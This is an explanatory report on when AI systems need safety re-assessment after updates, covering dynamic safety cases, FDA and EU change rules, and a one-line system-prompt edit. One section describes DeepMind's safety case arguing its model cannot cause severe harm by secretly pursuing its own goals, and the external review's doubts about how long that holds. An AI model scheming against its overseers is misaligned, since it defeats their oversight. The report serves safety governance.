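In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed using partly automated software to keep the safety case up to date. According to Lee and colleagues, the software links claims to current measurements of the system, so that a change in the measurements shows which claims need revising. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a safety case about cyberattacks.

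A *safety performance indicator* provides the connection. It is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing that threshold shows that a claim no longer holds. Aviation has long used such indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, also uses them.

Suppose a safety case claims that a model solves no more than 10% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a retrained version solves 14%. That claim is now false, so every claim that depends on it needs review. A separate claim about how well the company guards the model's weights can stay as it is. The higher score shows which part of the safety case no longer holds, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the system has become.

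### How much the risk has risen

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, calculate the increase in risk for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. If the network gives a wrong position, a backup should disengage it. In their invented figures, the backup did this in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. They define an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure, here no more than 2 failed disengagements in 10 taxi operations under the same conditions.

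To get more aircraft through, the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the backup acts. The backup fails the original requirement in 4 of the next 10 operations, which crosses the threshold. Denney and Pai add these results to the earlier tests, which gives 30 successes in 42 trials, or 71%. The same 10 operations raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%.

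With both changes, the estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 16 to 24 in a million, or 1.49 times the approved baseline. The risk stays in the same broad category, so checking only the category would not reveal the increase. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches about 240 in a million, which is 15 times the baseline and above the permitted level. There may still have been no accidents. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening *practical drift* and point out that a run of operations without incident makes it harder to notice.

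Their calculation gives the old evidence a lot of weight, because it pools 32 tests of the original backup with 10 operations of the relaxed one. If only the ten later operations count, the backup works 60% of the time and the risk is roughly double the baseline. The threshold would also cause many false alarms. A backup that still worked exactly 75% of the time would have about a 47% chance of failing three or more times in ten operations. Denney and Pai offer the figures only as illustrations, and acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt such calculations when the accidents are very rare.

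### What to repeat after an update

Lee and colleagues provide a template for arguing that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the safety performance indicators are within limits set in advance. The developer also records who approved the revised case.

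The comparison with the old version should be worded more strictly, so that the developer has to show that any drop in performance is smaller than a stated margin. Otherwise, a developer who tests less is more likely to pass, because a small test can easily miss a real drop. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in their case study of an AI tool that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders, but they compare the tool with people and don't test the template for updates.

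Pan and colleagues propose a simpler rule. Developers should document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and retest the parts it affects, and every written reliability case should list the events that require updating it. If an AI system modifies itself, Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting modification as a new version that needs independent testing and have a person confirm the consequential ones.

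The hard part of re-assessment is knowing what a change affects. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change to the software's predictions, and a developer who retested only the predictions could have missed it.

### How long DeepMind's safety case lasts

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines that safety case, including how long it remains valid.

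DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals against alert thresholds, which it sets below the capability levels it considers critical. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next test will stay below the critical level. This assumption is sound only if capabilities can't rise from the alert threshold to the critical level between tests. Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 60, the critical level is 80, and scores rise by 5 points a month. A model that scores just under 60 could have a successor that reaches 80 about four months later, so testing every six months would be too infrequent.

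The safety case argues that the model is safe because it lacks certain abilities. The reviewers' main worry about how long the case will stay valid is that DeepMind is working to strengthen some of those abilities. For example, a model that understands its own situation better is also a more useful product. The reviewers recommend adding an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

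They also found that the safety case didn't define the system or its use precisely enough. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Extending access from a few teams to the whole company would greatly change the model's operational profile without changing the model. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

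### American rules for medical devices

Regulators have had to specify which changes require re-assessment, and they have the most experience with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally had to make a further submission for later changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a 2022 law allowed manufacturers to plan for changes instead.

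A manufacturer can now include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications will still need a new submission.

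Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan, which required new evidence that the updated version met the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who are detected) and specificity (the share of patients without it who are correctly cleared). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse.

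Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of the plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% reported a protocol for making them, and 72% reported all four elements that the FDA recommends. Dabek and colleagues found that plans were generally accessible to both new and experienced manufacturers, but could not say why other manufacturers had not used them.

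*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher figure, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), but that still leaves five out of six without one. The sample probably doesn't include every device from that year, since the larger study averages about 265 a year.

The American experience also provides little evidence about chatbots, because as of June 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised for sale.

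### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The provider needs a new one after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance are exempt, much as they are under an American plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. A phrase such as "improvements to accuracy" could cover almost any retraining.

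These duties are not yet in force. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that are already regulated, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates.

In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers who sign it agree to update their risk report when they have reason to think their grounds for accepting a model's risks have been materially undermined. More training, new tools and changes in how people use the model can all have this effect.

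| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes count? | Those outside the plan may need a new submission | Unforeseen ones that affect compliance or purpose | Those that materially undermine the grounds for accepting the risks |
| Who decides? | The FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer applies it | The provider at first, with outside assessors for some products | The developer |
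| What must be repeated? | The tests in the plan | The conformity assessment | The risk assessment and the report |
| How soon? | Before the update goes into use | Whenever such a modification occurs | Before release if the change is deliberate, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

The American plans and the EU's modification rule both cover changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital starts using an unchanged tool on much older patients, the tool's failure rate may rise without triggering either. The AI Act addresses this through post-market monitoring, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still complies.

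According to *AEGIS*, the US FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual declines in performance because they are not reportable events. Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after they go on sale.

### Would a one-line edit trigger a review?

The brevity instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 is a good test case for all these designs, because one evaluation linked this short edit to a 3% drop in performance.

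The rule from Pan and colleagues would require a retest after the prompt edit, because they list prompts among the changes that require one. Under a dynamic safety case, the edit would lead to action only if an indicator crossed its threshold. If the case included a claim that the system solved at least 75% of its tasks, that claim would still be true after a fall from 80% to 77%.

Whether the edit to shorten answers would require re-assessment under a safety case like DeepMind's depends on what "model" covers. The external reviewers could not tell whether it meant the language model alone or also the surrounding software, memory, tools and safeguards. If it meant only the language model, the edit would not change anything the safety case describes. The EU code would probably not require a new report either, since shorter answers have little to do with the severe risks it covers.

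The rules for medical devices don't apply to a programming assistant, but the maker of a tool that summarises scans for doctors might add the same instruction. In the United States, it could do so without a new submission if its plan covered changes to instructions and the tool passed the tests in the plan. Otherwise, the maker would have to work out whether the edit needed a submission. In the EU, shorter summaries would not change the tool's purpose, so the law would require a re-assessment only if they omitted enough to affect compliance. To find out, the maker would have to test the tool, which is itself part of a re-assessment.

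The length of an edit is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The DeepMind reviewers cite a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

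Triggering a re-assessment also achieves little if the tests are too narrow. Anthropic's tests before release missed the drop. The company later promised to run broad tests for every change to the system prompt, which is closer to what was needed here than any of the legal rules.

### The cost of checking every change

Developers can object that a full review after every change is impractical. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to version 2.1.116 in ten days. Reviewing each of those 15 updates as thoroughly would take one person about five years.

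Expensive reviews can also discourage useful updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new European assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose AI model never changes. Such a model gradually loses accuracy as patients and medical practice change. The EU has proposed adding change control plans to its medical device law, but these plans would help only with changes that manufacturers can predict when they apply for assessment. Such predictions are often impossible for newer kinds of AI.

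Developers can make re-assessment less work by repeating only part of it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the effort needed to produce it again. After a change, engineers reopen the affected claims and rank them by effort and by importance for safety. Software repeats the checks that take little effort, and people review the complex or high-stakes claims. The checks that software repeats in this proposal are largely mathematical proofs about a formal model of an autonomous system. Nobody has a comparable formal model of a large language model, so its developer would have to rely on tests.

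Such tests can be affordable. If each task cost 50 cents (an invented figure), the roughly 1,400 tasks needed to notice a three-point drop from 80% would cost $700 for each new version. But 1,400 tasks without a serious failure would support only the claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below about 1 in 470. A routine test after every edit can therefore protect users from common faults, but re-assessment for rare and serious faults needs a different trigger. The kind of change is a reasonable trigger, because a developer knows without any measurement that it has, for example, given an agent internet access.

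### Splitting a large change into small ones

Any threshold also gives developers a reason to keep each change just below it. Suppose a rule requires a full review when an update raises the failure rate by more than 5%. A developer could release 20 updates that each raise it by 4%, bringing the failure rate to about 2.2 times the original (1.04²⁰) without triggering a full review. This can also happen when a developer releases often and isn't trying to avoid the rule.

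The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that had a full review. The second 4% increase would then bring the total to 8.2% and trigger a review. Denney and Pai's method does this by dividing the current risk by the approved baseline, so small relaxations add up. The Fibresolve plan similarly holds each new version to the original device's targets. If the rule required only that each version be no more than two percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could lower a sensitivity of 90% to 70%. With a fixed minimum of 85%, the third such update would fail.

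Neither comparison works for very rare failures, because no practical test can distinguish a 4% increase from no increase. A time limit like the EU code's six months doesn't depend on measuring the increase, but a developer that releases a new version every month could put out five versions between reviews.
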